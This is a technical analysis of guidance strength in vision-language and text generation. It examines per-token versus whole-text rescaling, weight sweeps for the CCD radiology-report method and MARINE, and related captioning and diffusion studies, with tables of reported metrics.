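These jumps are not visible in averages over thousands of reports because each report changes at a different weight. In a test on 20 images, a weight may appear best only because two or three reports changed. With sampling, the probabilities change gradually as w rises, but a single sampled report can still change abruptly.

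### Why rescaling each token changes the distribution over texts

The formulas above combine probabilities for one token, but users normally care about the whole report. For log-linear mixing and extrapolation, the intended distribution over complete texts is

$$P^*(y) = \frac{P(y)^{1-w}\,Q(y)^{w}}{Z}$$

P(y) and Q(y) are the probabilities of the complete text y without and with the labels. This formula rescales once, over all possible texts. Actual software rescales at every token, so it samples from

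$$\frac{P(y)^{1-w}\,Q(y)^{w}}{Z_1 Z_2 \cdots Z_T}$$

where $Z_t$ is the sum used for rescaling at step t. Each sum depends on the words already written, so different texts have different denominators.

For example, suppose a report has two words. The first is "Heart" with probability 0.60 or "Effusion" with probability 0.40, whether or not the model has the labels. After "Effusion", the next word is always "present". After "Heart", the probability of "normal" is 0.90 without the labels and 0.10 with them, and otherwise the model writes "enlarged".

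| Report | Without labels | With labels | Per token, w = 0.5 | Whole text, w = 0.5 | Per token, w = 2 | Whole text, w = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Heart normal" | 0.54 | 0.06 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| "Heart enlarged" | 0.06 | 0.54 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| "Effusion present" | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.08 |

The per-token method starts with "Heart" 60% of the time at every weight, because both predictions give the first word the same probabilities. At w = 0.5, the whole-text formula starts with "Heart" less often, because the predictions differ on the words that follow. At w = 2, it starts with "Heart" 92% of the time, because the labels greatly increase the probability of "Heart enlarged". Per-token guidance can't account for later words when it chooses the first one, so it may correct a statement about the heart once the sentence has begun but do little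 to make the report mention the heart.

Zhao and colleagues ignore this difference when they derive MARINE. They multiply the per-token formula over all steps and treat the result as proportional to the whole-text formula, which drops the $Z_t$ terms as if they were constant. The later version, *Mitigating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models via Image-Grounded Guidance*, repeats this step, and Sanchez and colleagues do the same for text models. The methods still work as per-token rules, but w is not the exponent of a known distribution over reports.

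Karan and Du (2025) prove in *Reasoning with Sampling* that using temperature to sharpen each token's probabilities is not the same as sharpening the probabilities of complete texts, because the per-token method adds up the probabilities of all possible continuations before raising the total to a power. *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives a short proof that the two agree only if the product of the per-step normalizing sums is the same for every text. The argument also applies to guidance.

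Log-linear mixing is an exception at w = 0 and w = 1, where it reproduces one of the two predictions and every $Z_t$ equals one. FUDGE is also exact at w = 1 if its classifier is perfect, because each step's denominator cancels with the previous step's score. At other positive weights, these terms generally don't cancel.

Chan and colleagues illustrate the difference with GPT-2. They combined the prompts "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is" to find people who are both. Compared with the whole-text product, the per-token product gave too much probability to "a great guy" and too little to "Carl Sagan", because "a" is a likely next word under both prompts. They then scored 200 completions with a prompt that asked for a physicist and author. These scores correlated strongly with the whole-text product (0.958) but only weakly with the per-token product (0.090). This is one small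 example, but the mechanism is general.

Text models that fill in many tokens in parallel have a similar problem. *What Exactly Does Guidance Do in Masked Discrete Diffusion Models* (2025) gives an example in which their guided samples differ from the intended distribution at every positive guidance weight.

Correcting the distortion is possible but takes a lot of computation. Chan and colleagues kept several partial reports or answers, weighted them by how well they matched the whole-text target, and copied the promising ones. For rules that require agreement, closer approximations to the target mostly had higher accuracy. But *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) found that samplers for a similar whole-text target don't reach it with realistic amounts of computation.

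Sampling from the intended distribution does not always give better results. *Local and Global Decoding in Text Generation* (Gareev, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) compared per-token and whole-text rescaling for top-k and top-p sampling, and the whole-text versions did worse in most configurations. For guidance, it therefore seems sensible to keep the per-token method, which needs less compute, and to choose w by testing finished reports instead of relying on what the formula implies.

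Beam search compares candidates with different earlier words, so rescaling the combined log-probabilities at each step can change their ranking. If the software rescales them before adding them up, it ranks finished texts by the per-token formula. Otherwise, it ranks them by the whole-text formula. Two programs that appear to use the same rule can therefore favor different reports at the same w.

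## How the weights change chest X-ray reports

Zhang and colleagues tested CCD using MAIRA-2 on the MIMIC-CXR test set, varying each of its three weights while holding the other two at their defaults (α = 0.5, β = 0.5, γ = 10). Of the two main weights, raising α, which controls prompt mixing, brought the reports closer to the radiologists' wording, while raising β, the bias weight, moved them further away. There is therefore no single trade-off between fluency and accuracy, and the point at which guidance becomes too strong differs for each weight.

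### The prompt-mixing weight

| α | ROUGE-L | BERTScore | RadGraph-F1 | CheXbert-F1, five findings | CheXbert-F1, 14 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 19.57 | 49.56 | 16.23 | 16.14 | 10.57 |
| 0 | 18.22 | 49.40 | 16.71 | 19.02 | 12.06 |
| 0.25 | 19.71 | 50.73 | 17.56 | 16.89 | 10.52 |
| 0.5 | 20.70 | 51.62 | 19.01 | 27.05 | 16.02 |
| 0.75 | 20.89 | 51.80 | 18.36 | 33.00 | 21.36 |
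| 1 | 20.95 | 51.69 | 18.45 | 33.54 | 17.73 |

(The first two rows differ because the bias on label words is still active at α = 0.)

ROUGE-L rises with each increase in the guidance weight, though most of the gain comes by 0.5. RadGraph-F1 peaks at 0.5, but CheXbert-F1 on the five common findings keeps rising until it is about double the unguided score.

The CheXbert scores don't improve consistently as α increases, although Zhang and colleagues write that they do. Both scores are lower at 0.25, where the expert's findings have almost no net effect on them, than at 0, and the five-finding score then jumps by ten points at 0.5. Greedy decoding may account for the jump, if many words reach their switching points between 0.25 and 0.5. It doesn't explain the earlier drop, and the paper doesn't explain it either.

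The 14-label score also falls by 3.6 points between 0.75 and 1, while the five-finding score rises slightly, so the loss must come from the other nine labels. Part of it may come from "No Finding", because a model that follows only the anchor prompt may rarely write a normal report. The paper has no scores for individual labels, so this can't be checked.

The best α depends on the score. Of the nine scores in the paper, three peak at 0.5, three at 0.75 and three at 1. Compared with the default of 0.5, α = 0.75 is better on six of the nine. It adds 5.95 points on the five findings and 5.34 on the 14 labels, but lowers RadGraph-F1 by 0.65 points. The default is reasonable for someone who cares most about RadGraph-F1, but the sweep doesn't show that it is the best setting overall.

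At α = 1, the software can skip the prediction from the normal prompt, which probably accounts for most of CCD's extra running time. All nine scores are still higher than without guidance. For MAIRA-2, mixing the two predictions adds about half a point of RadGraph-F1, so a user who needs speed could do without it.

### The bias weight and the bias cap

The bias can multiply a token's odds by at most γ^β, where γ is the cap. The table combines the sweeps of β and γ, ordered by this maximum, with α fixed at 0.5.

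| β | γ | Largest multiplier | ROUGE-L | RadGraph-F1 | CheXbert-F1, five findings | CheXbert-F1, 14 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1.00 | 20.73 | 18.78 | 21.02 | 11.47 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.41 | 20.70 | 18.85 | 22.20 | 12.45 |
| 0.25 | 10 | 1.78 | 20.72 | 18.83 | 22.68 | 12.69 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 2.24 | 20.71 | 18.98 | 25.52 | 14.52 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 3.16 | 20.70 | 19.01 | 27.05 | 16.02 |
| 0.75 | 10 | 5.62 | 20.51 | 18.97 | 28.42 | 17.95 |
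| 1 | 10 | 10.0 | 19.85 | 18.64 | 28.15 | 19.65 |
| 0.5 | None | No limit | 20.35 | 18.85 | 26.21 | 16.35 |

Up to a multiplier of about 3, the bias barely worsens the wording. Raising β from 0 to 0.5 lowers ROUGE-L by 0.03 and adds 6.03 points to the score on the five findings. The trade-off is worse from β = 0.5 to β = 1. ROUGE-L falls by another 0.85, the five-finding score gains only 1.10 points, and the main benefit is a further 3.63 points on the 14 labels. If over-guidance begins in this sweep, it begins between β = 0.75 and β = 1.

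Even at β = 1, all nine scores are higher than without guidance. This is partly because the guidance is never very strong, with a largest multiplier of only ten. The sweep therefore provides little information about much stronger guidance, such as the settings at which PPLM's text degraded badly.

RadGraph-F1 barely changes with β, ranging from 18.64 to 19.01. *CCS* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of generating reports on the MIMIC-CXR test split, and its 95% confidence interval for the difference in RadGraph-F1 was about one point wide. Reports at neighboring values of β probably share much of their text, so the uncertainty here may be smaller, but a range of 0.37 points is still too narrow to identify a best value. The choice between greedy decoding and sampling seems to matter more. LLaVA-Rad's unguided RadGraph-F1 is 22.35 with greedy decoding in the CCD paper and 21.28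 with sampling in *CCS*.

### Why the bias weight and the cap need tuning together

The 14-label score rises steadily down the table, even though the first seven rows come from two separate sweeps. The five-finding score also rises until a small drop in the seventh row. The largest multiplier predicts both CheXbert scores better than β or γ does alone. Tuning γ after choosing β mostly adjusts this multiplier again. The effect of γ also depends on β. Raising γ from 2 to 10 raises the largest multiplier from 1.19 to 1.78 at β = 0.25, but from 2 to 10 at β = 1. At β = 0, γ has no effect.

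β and γ aren't fully interchangeable, because pairs with the same maximum multiplier can treat moderately confident scores differently. The maximum is 3.16 with either β = 0.5 and γ = 10 or β = 1 and γ = 3.16, and a classifier score of 0.99 has the same effect under both pairs. But a score of 0.7 multiplies the odds by 1.53 under the first pair and by 2.33 under the second. A high β with a low cap therefore treats a fairly confident score almost like a certain one, which makes sense only if the classifier is reliable in the middle of its range.

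A cleaner way to search is to first choose the largest multiplier, M, since it accounts for most of the effect, and then try two or three values of β, setting the cap γ to M^(1/β) each time to keep M fixed.

To give the classifier more influence, it's probably slightly better to raise β moderately, which strengthens all its scores, than to remove the cap on extreme ones. Without the cap, a classifier score of 0.999 multiplies a word's odds by about 32 at β = 0.5. With the cap at 10, β = 0.75 does better than that uncapped setting on six of the nine metrics, including ROUGE-L, RadGraph-F1 and both CheXbert metrics. The differences are small, though, and averages could hide the rare report that a single overconfident score ruined.

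### Removing one part at a time

The rows with α = 0 and β = 0 also serve as tests of what each part of CCD contributes.

| Setting | ROUGE-L | RadGraph-F1 | CheXbert-F1, five findings | CheXbert-F1, 14 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 19.57 | 16.23 | 16.14 | 10.57 |
| Bias only (α = 0, β = 0.5) | 18.22 | 16.71 | 19.02 | 12.06 |
| Anchor prompt only (α = 0.5, β = 0) | 20.73 | 18.78 | 21.02 | 11.47 |
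| Both | 20.70 | 19.01 | 27.05 | 16.02 |

The bias alone makes the wording worse than no guidance. ROUGE-L falls by 1.35 points, and BLEU and BERTScore also fall. With the anchor prompt, adding the same bias lowers ROUGE-L by only 0.03 points. The prompt may lead the base model to write sentences in which the expert's findings fit, so the bias shifts the choice between words that already make sense. Without the prompt, the same bias would disrupt ordinary phrasing more often. The paper includes no example reports from the bias-only setting, which would help test this explanation.

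Using the anchor prompt and the bias together also raises the CheXbert scores by more than the sum of their separate gains. On the five findings, the prompt alone adds 4.88 points and the bias alone adds 2.88, a sum of 7.76, but together they add 10.91. On the 14 labels, the separate gains sum to 2.39 points, and the joint gain is 5.45. On RadGraph-F1, the separate gains sum to 3.03 points, slightly more than the joint gain of 2.78.

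Because of this interaction, the best β at α = 0.5 may not be the best β at α = 0.75, and Zhang and colleagues tested the two weights together at only a few points. Their sweeps cover 12 distinct combinations of the three weights, all with at least one of α and β at 0.5. Zhang and colleagues write on their project page that RadGraph-F1 peaks when both weights are 0.5, but the sweeps show only that 0.5 is the best tested value of each weight when the other is 0.5.

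In the paper's table for the removal test, removing the anchor prompt lowers RadGraph-F1 by 12% and the five-finding score by 30%, while removing the bias lowers them by 1% and 22%. These figures don't match a summary on Xi Zhang's website, which says that removing either stage lowers factual metrics by roughly 5–8%. The paper also says that removing the bias lowers scores less than removing the anchor prompt does. That is true of most scores, but the 14-label score drops slightly more when the bias is removed.

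### Do high weights make the reports wordy?

Zhang and colleagues attribute the declines at high weights to verbosity. They say a high α makes the model describe more findings than necessary, and a high β makes it dwell on findings it would have mentioned anyway. They don't give report lengths for any setting, so this explanation has to be tested indirectly.

Verbosity explains the α results poorly. Words that don't match the reference lower both ROUGE-L and BLEU, yet both scores are highest at α = 1, where the reports are supposedly too wordy. The reports may well get longer as α increases, because BLEU penalizes short outputs and rises from 1.26 to 2.94 over the sweep. If so, the extra words match the radiologists' text about as well as the rest does. The declines in RadGraph-F1 above α = 0.5 are some evidence of superfluous or wrong clinical detail, which is a narrower problem than verbosity.

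For β, the explanation is more plausible, and simple arithmetic shows how little extra text it would take. In its usual form, ROUGE-L is

$$\text{ROUGE-L} = \frac{2L}{m+n}$$

where L is the length of the longest shared word sequence, m is the length of the reference and n is the length of the generated report. Suppose a report and its reference are both 50 words long. If L stays the same, the fall from 20.73 to 19.85 requires m + n to grow by 4.4%, which is about four extra words. One added phrase per report would be enough, and it might even name a real finding that the radiologist left out.

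The same fall would occur without any extra length if the bias led the model to swap synonyms, leave out routine denials or repeat a finding. Counting words, repeated findings and denials at each value of β would distinguish these causes, and is easy once the reports exist.

ROUGE-L can also rise without the writing getting better. In tests of one report-writing model, *Measuring What VLMs Don't Say* (2026) found that greedy and beam search produced almost only repeated templates, which inflated the similarity scores. Only 0.3–0.5% of the reports were unique. Zhang and colleagues used greedy decoding, so part of the ROUGE-L gain from α could come from more repetitive reports. Measuring the share of unique reports at each α would help test this.

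### Does each stage correct a different kind of error?

According to Zhang and colleagues, the anchor prompt is meant to reduce omissions and the bias is meant to reduce false findings. This makes some sense, since the anchor prompt lists only findings that the expert considers present. But the bias can promote findings as well as discourage them, so it could reduce either kind of error.

The published scores can't separate the two, because F1 combines them into one number:

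$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

TP is the number of correct findings, FP the number of false ones and FN the number of omissions. Consider a set of reports that should contain 100 findings in total, with two invented outcomes of guidance:

| | Correct | False | Omitted | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before guidance | 20 | 20 | 80 | 0.29 |
| Guidance removes every false finding | 20 | 0 | 80 | 0.33 |
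| Guidance adds 10 correct and 30 false findings | 30 | 50 | 70 | 0.33 |

The last two outcomes have the same F1, although a radiologist would find them very different to work with. Precision (the share of stated findings that are correct) and recall (the share of real findings that the report states) would distinguish them, and both can be calculated from the CheXbert labels already used for the F1 scores.

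The two explanations that Zhang and colleagues give for a high β are also hard to reconcile. If the bias mainly removed false findings, the reports should get shorter, not more verbose. Zhang and colleagues also write that a strong bias amplifies true findings as well as suppressing false ones. That is probably closer to the truth, but it makes the division of roles less neat.

Radiologists' error marks suggest that the CheXbert gains, whichever stage produced them, mostly reflect fewer omissions. In *RadEval*, which also describes the software that computed CCD's scores, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had radiologists mark the errors in three generated reports for each of 208 studies. They then calculated the rank correlation between automatic scores and error counts, where −1 would mean that better scores always went with fewer errors. Among reports on the same study, CheXbert's correlation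 with clinically significant omissions was −0.50. For false findings, the best correlation of any metric was −0.08, with a confidence interval that included zero.

This within-study result is the relevant one because the weight sweeps also compare different reports on the same patients. Given that result, the rise from 21.02 to 27.05 with the bias is decent evidence that the reports omit fewer findings, but almost no evidence about whether they contain fewer false ones. Whether the bias reduces these hallucinations, as it is meant to, remains open.

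### Which score should set the weight?

The default α is based on RadGraph-F1, but the CheXbert scores are best when α is 0.75 or more. *RadOT-Eval* (2026) compared such scores with the errors that radiologists marked in 100 pairs of reports. For clinically significant errors, the correlation was 0.41 for CheXbert, 0.20 for BERTScore, 0.16 for RadGraph-F1 and 0.10 for BLEU. Taken at face value, these correlations are a reason to trust CheXbert more and to raise α above the default.

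CheXbert's advantage isn't consistent. When Xu and colleagues pooled reports from different studies, higher CheXbert scores were associated with slightly more significant errors. Both comparisons also used reports that no classifier had steered, so they may not apply to CCD, which promotes the same labels that CheXbert counts. Both α = 0.5 and α = 0.75 seem defensible for MAIRA-2, and choosing between them requires separate counts of omissions and false findings, ideally from radiologists.

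### Other base models at the same weights

Zhang and colleagues also ran CCD on three other medical models, with all weights at their defaults. The table shows scores on MIMIC-CXR without and with CCD. RaTEScore measures the accuracy of medical terms and partly accounts for synonyms and negation.

| Base model | BERTScore | RaTEScore | CheXbert-F1, five findings | CheXbert-F1, 14 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
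| LLaVA-Med | 38.19 → 35.00 | 43.91 → 46.05 | 25.78 → 42.30 | 21.89 → 33.14 |
| MAIRA-2 | 49.56 → 51.62 | 50.82 → 53.32 | 16.14 → 27.05 | 10.57 → 16.02 |
| Libra | 50.52 → 53.06 | 53.13 → 55.30 | 59.46 → 60.02 | 51.76 → 52.78 |
| LLaVA-Rad | 53.32 → 54.24 | 53.97 → 55.70 | 58.21 → 58.22 | 54.48 → 54.63 |

LLaVA-Med gains the most on the CheXbert scores but is the only model whose BERTScore falls. Its ROUGE-L also falls, from 15.60 to 15.00, and its BLEU falls from 0.95 to 0.65. LLaVA-Med is a general biomedical assistant, while the other three models were built to write radiology reports.

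The anchor prompt may have caused LLaVA-Med's 3.2-point drop in BERTScore with CCD. The model's score also fell in unguided tests that added sections of the original report to its prompt, by between 0.8 points for the "technique" section and 8.1 for the "comparison" section. If extra prompt text is the cause, a lower α would restore some of the wording, the opposite of its effect on MAIRA-2. This is only a guess, because nobody has published a sweep for LLaVA-Med and the bias could also be the cause. Two runs, one with α = 0 and one with β = 0, would largely settle which is responsible.

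Libra and LLaVA-Rad both gain almost nothing on the five common findings, so there is little reason to expect a higher β to help either. Libra's RadGraph-F1 still rises from 20.46 to 22.65, perhaps because its reports become more conventional.

The same weights can also work differently on images from another source. On IU-Xray, Libra's BERTScore falls slightly, from 51.59 to 50.92, although it rose by 2.5 points on MIMIC-CXR. LLaVA-Rad's rises from 48.37 to 56.38, a much larger gain than on MIMIC-CXR. LLaVA-Med gets worse again, and its score for describing change over time drops from 60.23 to 49.00. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't tune the weights for each model and that doing so is critical for balancing wording against clinical accuracy.

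### The recommended range

In their documentation, Zhang and colleagues recommend values between 0.3 and 0.7 for both α and β.

The sweep supports this range for β well, at least for MAIRA-2. Between 0.25 and 0.75, ROUGE-L changes by only 0.21 and RadGraph-F1 by 0.18, so a poor choice within the range lowers these two scores only slightly. The upper half of the range gives better CheXbert scores.

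The range for α is less safe. At 0.25, just below the lower limit, both CheXbert scores are about the same as without guidance, and at 0.5 they are more than 50% higher. The improvement begins between these values, but the paper has no report-generation results at 0.3 or 0.4. A user who starts at 0.3 to be cautious may get little benefit and wrongly conclude that the classifier doesn't help. With MAIRA-2, it makes more sense to start at 0.5 and test higher values, including 0.75, which is just above the recommended range. With a model such as LLaVA-Med, whose wording gets worse at the default settings, the first test should use a lower α.

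## Effects of guidance strength in other systems

In other systems, raising the guidance weight usually keeps moving the output toward the guidance signal, while other measures of quality level off or fall. The weight at which they do so varies widely, partly because papers use different scales for their weights. MARINE is the closest comparison with CCD, and its developers also recommend weights between 0.3 and 0.7, though their evidence for the upper limit is thin.

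### MARINE with one object detector

MARINE uses the same log-linear mixing as CCD's prompt-mixing step, but with a list of detected objects in the prompt. At w = 1, it uses only the prediction made with the list.

In the first version, from February 2024, Zhao and colleagues tested six open models, each with a language model of about seven billion parameters. The models wrote short captions for 500 photographs from MSCOCO, a public collection with labels for 80 kinds of object. The guidance used either labels from a detector called DETR or the true labels, to estimate what a perfect detector would achieve. Each cell below gives the result without guidance, with DETR's labels and with the true labels.

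| Base model | Captions with a hallucinated object (%) | Real objects mentioned (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 26.1 / 24.3 / 13.8 | 46.1 / 67.8 / 92.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 7.5 / 7.5 / 6.4 | 40.9 / 60.7 / 71.0 |
| MiniGPT-v2 | 11.6 / 10.0 / 8.9 | 36.5 / 62.2 / 76.2 |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 5.9 / 4.8 / 2.8 | 36.1 / 50.0 / 54.4 |
| InstructBLIP | 5.3 / 2.8 / 2.3 | 31.2 / 37.8 / 34.4 |
| LLaMA-Adapter-v2 | 27.1 / 14.8 / 13.2 | 50.9 / 59.3 / 53.8 |

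With DETR's labels, every model mentioned a larger share of the real objects, with gains of 6.6 to 25.7 percentage points. The share of captions with a false object dropped by almost half for InstructBLIP and LLaMA-Adapter-v2, but by little or nothing for the two LLaVA models.

True labels didn't eliminate hallucinations either. LLaVA mentioned 92.3% of the real objects, but 13.8% of its captions still contained a false one, so a better detector can only partly solve the problem. Zhao and colleagues illustrate MARINE's benefit with mPLUG-Owl2, reporting that its hallucination rate fell from 5.9% to 2.8%, but that result used true labels, and with DETR the rate fell only to 4.8%.

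### The sweep from 0 to 1

Zhao and colleagues varied MARINE's weight from 0 to 1 and present the results as graphs. Hallucination rates fell as the weight rose, and some models did best at w = 1. The paper gives average reductions of 22.0% in the share of captions with a hallucinated object and 35.2% in the share of object mentions that are hallucinated. These figures match the six-model averages in the main results, so they probably don't measure the effect of changing the weight.

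The main evidence against w = 1 is one example. When asked what precautions a girl had taken to stay dry, LLaVA answered at w = 0.5 that she was holding an umbrella. At w = 1 it also mentioned a backpack and a truck, and suggested that she was waiting for her mother. The sentences are fluent but stray from the question. The added prompt may be the cause, because it instructs the model to focus on the visible objects, and at w = 1 the prediction without that instruction has no influence.

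The sweep stops at w = 1, so it provides no evidence about extrapolation.

### What changed in the later version

Zhao and colleagues published a revised paper at ICML, a machine learning conference, in July 2025, with five models instead of six. A manuscript of the revision leaves out LLaMA-Adapter-v2. In the first version, GPT-4V scored the models' answers to a set of open-ended questions, and LLaMA-Adapter-v2 was the only model it rated less accurate with MARINE (5.0 out of 10, compared with 6.1 without it).

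For the manuscript's main results, Zhao and colleagues used greedy decoding, a weight of 0.7 and only the objects that both DETR and a second vision model, RAM++, reported. The results without and with guidance give two exact points on the strength curve:

| Base model | Captions with a hallucinated object (%), w = 0 → 0.7 | Real objects mentioned (%), w = 0 → 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 26.6 → 17.8 | 47.4 → 50.8 |
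| LLaVA-1.5 | 8.8 → 6.2 | 41.1 → 44.3 |
| MiniGPT-v2 | 8.2 → 11.8 | 41.1 → 49.7 |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 6.2 → 4.2 | 38.8 → 41.4 |
| InstructBLIP | 5.0 → 2.2 | 33.2 → 36.3 |

Four of the models hallucinated less and mentioned more real objects. MiniGPT-v2 gained the most recall but hallucinated more, so one weight doesn't suit every model. With 500 captions, a rate near 6% has a standard error of about one percentage point, so some of the smaller changes may be due to chance.

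The balance of benefits also shifted between versions. For LLaVA, guidance originally added 21.7 points of recall and removed only 1.8 points of hallucinated captions. In the revision it added 3.4 points and removed 8.8. Several settings changed at once, but the stricter list of objects probably explains much of the difference. A separate test in the manuscript compared different lists for LLaVA:

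| Objects added to the prompt | Captions with a hallucinated object (%) | Object mentions that are hallucinated (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6 | 10.5 |
| Reported by both detectors | 17.8 | 7.2 |
| Reported by DETR | 27.6 | 8.4 |
| Reported by RAM++ | 29.0 | 9.1 |
| Reported by either detector | 30.4 | 9.7 |

With the longest list, more of LLaVA's captions contained a hallucination than with no guidance. The share of false mentions still fell slightly, presumably because the captions named more objects. Changing the list moved the share of LLaVA's captions with a hallucination by up to 12.6 points, while turning guidance on with the best list moved it by 8.8 points. For a model like this, making the expert's labels more precise may help more than fine adjustments to w. LLaVA-1.5, however, did slightly better with the longest list (5.4% against 6.2%).

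Guidance can also make a model miss objects that are in the image. On POPE's hardest yes-or-no questions, where the absent objects are ones that often appear alongside those in the image, mPLUG-Owl2's precision rose from 65.5% to 83.4% but its recall fell from 94.9% to 82.0%. Across the five models, average accuracy on these questions was 73.2% without guidance, 79.9% with the detectors and 85.2% with true labels.

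The manuscript also reports surprisingly low caption recall with true labels, 12.6% for LLaVA and 2.7% for MiniGPT-v2. These figures are probably errors. Based on MiniGPT-v2's other scores, 63 of its 500 captions contained a hallucinated object, and hallucinated objects made up 3.8% of all object mentions. The captions would then contain about 1,600 correct mentions, which is hard to reconcile with missing 97% of the real objects.

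### Text quality with MARINE

Zhao and colleagues compared text quality only with and without guidance, so their results don't show how it changes with guidance strength. On 50 photographs, LLaVA's ROUGE-L rose from 22.06 to 26.02. For mPLUG-Owl2, whose captions were already much closer to the references, ROUGE-L fell from 36.26 to 36.01, and six of the seven similarity scores fell. On 90 open-ended questions, mPLUG-Owl2's ROUGE-L fell from 40.24 to 38.54.

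The manuscript describes a "consistent enhancement" in text quality, but this holds only for LLaVA. A plausible explanation is that guidance improves the wording of a model that starts far from the reference style and slightly disrupts the wording of one that is already close to it. MARINE also nearly doubled the time per token, from 26.3 to 52.2 milliseconds.

### Three meanings of w = 1

MARINE brings in new information from another model, while many other guidance methods amplify what the base model already has. Their weights start from a different place:

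| System | What the two predictions differ in | Weight for ordinary output | Meaning of w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCD's prompt mixing | Anchor prompt | 0 | Anchored prediction only |
| MARINE | List of detected objects | 0 | Prediction with the list only |
| Guided captioning (2023) | Image | 1 | No added guidance |
| Modaliff (2026) | Image, text or audio input | 1 | No added guidance |
| Masked-diffusion study (2026) | Prompt | 0 | Prompt's effect applied twice |

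Adding 1 to a weight from the masked-diffusion study puts it on the same scale as the weights in guided captioning. No such conversion works for MARINE's weights, because MARINE adds a detector's list, while guided captioning amplifies the image's effect.

### Guided captioning

In *Guiding image captioning models toward more specific captions*, Kornblith, Li and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a captioning model while hiding the image half the time, so that it could predict captions both with and without the image. They generated captions with greedy decoding at guidance weights from 1 to 4.

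The main reference-based score was CIDEr, which measures agreement with human captions and gives more weight to distinctive phrases. CLIPScore measures how well the caption matches the image according to CLIP. The retrieval rate is the share of captions for which CLIP picks the right image out of the test set. The results for w = 3 come from a workshop paper, *Classifier-Free Guidance Makes Image Captioning Models More Descriptive* (Kornblith, 2023).

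| w | CIDEr | CLIPScore | Retrieval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no added guidance) | 126.1 | 0.775 | 26.5% |
| 2 | 78.6 | 0.808 | 44.6% |
| 3 | 41.7 | 0.808 | 49.4% |

Agreement with the reference captions, measured by CIDEr, was highest without added guidance, although a small increase to w = 1.2 lowered the score by only two points. The score fell partly because the references tend to be generic. One guided caption used "station wagon" where the human caption used "car", and the more specific term is more informative but scores worse.

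Some of the decline is a real loss of quality, however. At w = 3 the captions became repetitive and clearly less grammatical. Raising w from 2 to 3 nearly halved CIDEr and left CLIPScore unchanged, and w = 4 did no better than w = 3 even on the two CLIP-based measures.

Those measures can't show whether the extra detail is correct. Kornblith and colleagues cite an earlier model, trained directly to maximize CLIPScore, that reached a CLIPScore of 0.860 but a CIDEr of only 11.2. Captions can evidently have a high CLIPScore and still be very different from the reference captions.

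Another experiment used a captioning system that mixes in a separate language model with two billion parameters. The system multiplies the language model's probability for the text by the ratio of the captioner's probability with the image to its probability without it. Each probability in the ratio has its own exponent, and the system worked better with a larger exponent on the one that uses the image.

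Guiding a captioner trained on noisy web data with a language model raised CIDEr from 21.8 to 57.4 when the language model's prompt contained 20 example captions. The language model never received the image, so most of the gain probably came from matching the style of the references. For a captioner already trained on MSCOCO captions, the guidance improved the trade-off only slightly. A higher reference score under guidance is therefore weak evidence that the text describes the image better.

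### Modaliff and its joint weights

*Modaliff* (Kieu, Do and colleagues, 2026) tested guidance weights of 1, 3, 5 and 7 on a model that generates text, images or audio by gradually removing noise from a set of vectors. A language model then turns the text vectors into words. For image captions, CIDEr rose sharply at first and then leveled off, with a slight drop at 7, while the captions' match with the image kept improving. Audio captions followed the same pattern. When the model generated sound from text, quality was best at 3 and declined at higher weights.

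The contrast with the 2023 captioning results may come from differences between the unguided models. Kornblith and colleagues had fine-tuned their model on MSCOCO captions, so its unguided output already resembled the references. Modaliff learned from other image-text data and had more room to improve. The same reasoning fits MARINE, which improved LLaVA's wording more than mPLUG-Owl2's.

Modaliff can also combine two inputs, each with its own weight. Kieu and colleagues tested 20 pairs of weights for writing text from an image and a sound, with image weights from 2 to 6 and audio weights from 1 to 3. They generated 1,000 samples for each pair and measured how well the text matched each input.

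A higher image weight generally improved the match with the image and worsened the match with the audio. But once the audio weight exceeded half the image weight, the text matched both inputs less well. Raising the weight on one input can therefore worsen the match even with that input. The ratio of the weights mattered more than their overall size. Kieu and colleagues settled on 4 for the image and 1.5 for the audio.

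Fine-tuning the model on captions that describe both inputs did better still, raising the match score from 21.92 to 24.28 for the image and from 17.13 to 18.35 for the sound. The grid measures only these matches, not how well the text reads.

CCD's two main weights also interact, and the Modaliff grid is a good template for testing them in pairs. Modaliff's weight values don't transfer to CCD, because Modaliff applies them to vectors before any text is generated.

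### Fluency in a text-only diffusion model

The most direct recent evidence on fluency comes from a text-only model. Zhou, Wang and Van de Cruys (2026), in *Commitment Before Realization*, studied LLaDA-Instruct, which fills in masked tokens instead of writing left to right. They tested it on 13 kinds of writing task, such as including certain keywords or keeping to a set length, with 200 prompts for each. Their main guidance weight was 2, equivalent to 3 on the captioning scale.

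Zhou and colleagues report that moderate guidance can lower perplexity compared with no guidance, but guidance that is too strong can raise it.

Guidance at the main setting also clearly reduced fluency. On 905 prompts, guidance throughout gave a success rate of 83% and a perplexity of 123. Switching it off partway lowered perplexity to 85 and left success almost unchanged at 82%. In earlier runs, these prompts had all had a safe point to stop guidance, so the comparison probably overstates how often guidance is unnecessary.

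In every kind of task, guidance also helped some prompts, harmed others and made no difference to the rest. A weight that looks harmless on average may therefore be too strong for a sizable group of inputs. The size of that group in image-based systems is unknown, because these tasks involved neither an image nor an expert classifier.

### Choosing a weight for a new system

The score closest to the guidance signal is a poor basis for choosing the weight. In guided captioning and Modaliff, the match with the image held steady or kept rising at weights where other scores fell, much as CCD's five-finding CheXbert-F1 did. A better basis is a measure that the expert doesn't directly influence, such as human counts of false and missing statements.

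Recommended ranges transfer much less well. MARINE's weight and CCD's α are used in the same formula, so their recommended ranges, both 0.3 to 0.7, can be compared. But neither sweep shows a general decline above 0.7, and some of the best scores in both were at 1. CCD's β multiplies a classifier's log-odds instead of mixing two predictions, so it has the same recommended range only by coincidence. The damage at w = 3 in guided captioning doesn't indicate a safe value for any of these weights.

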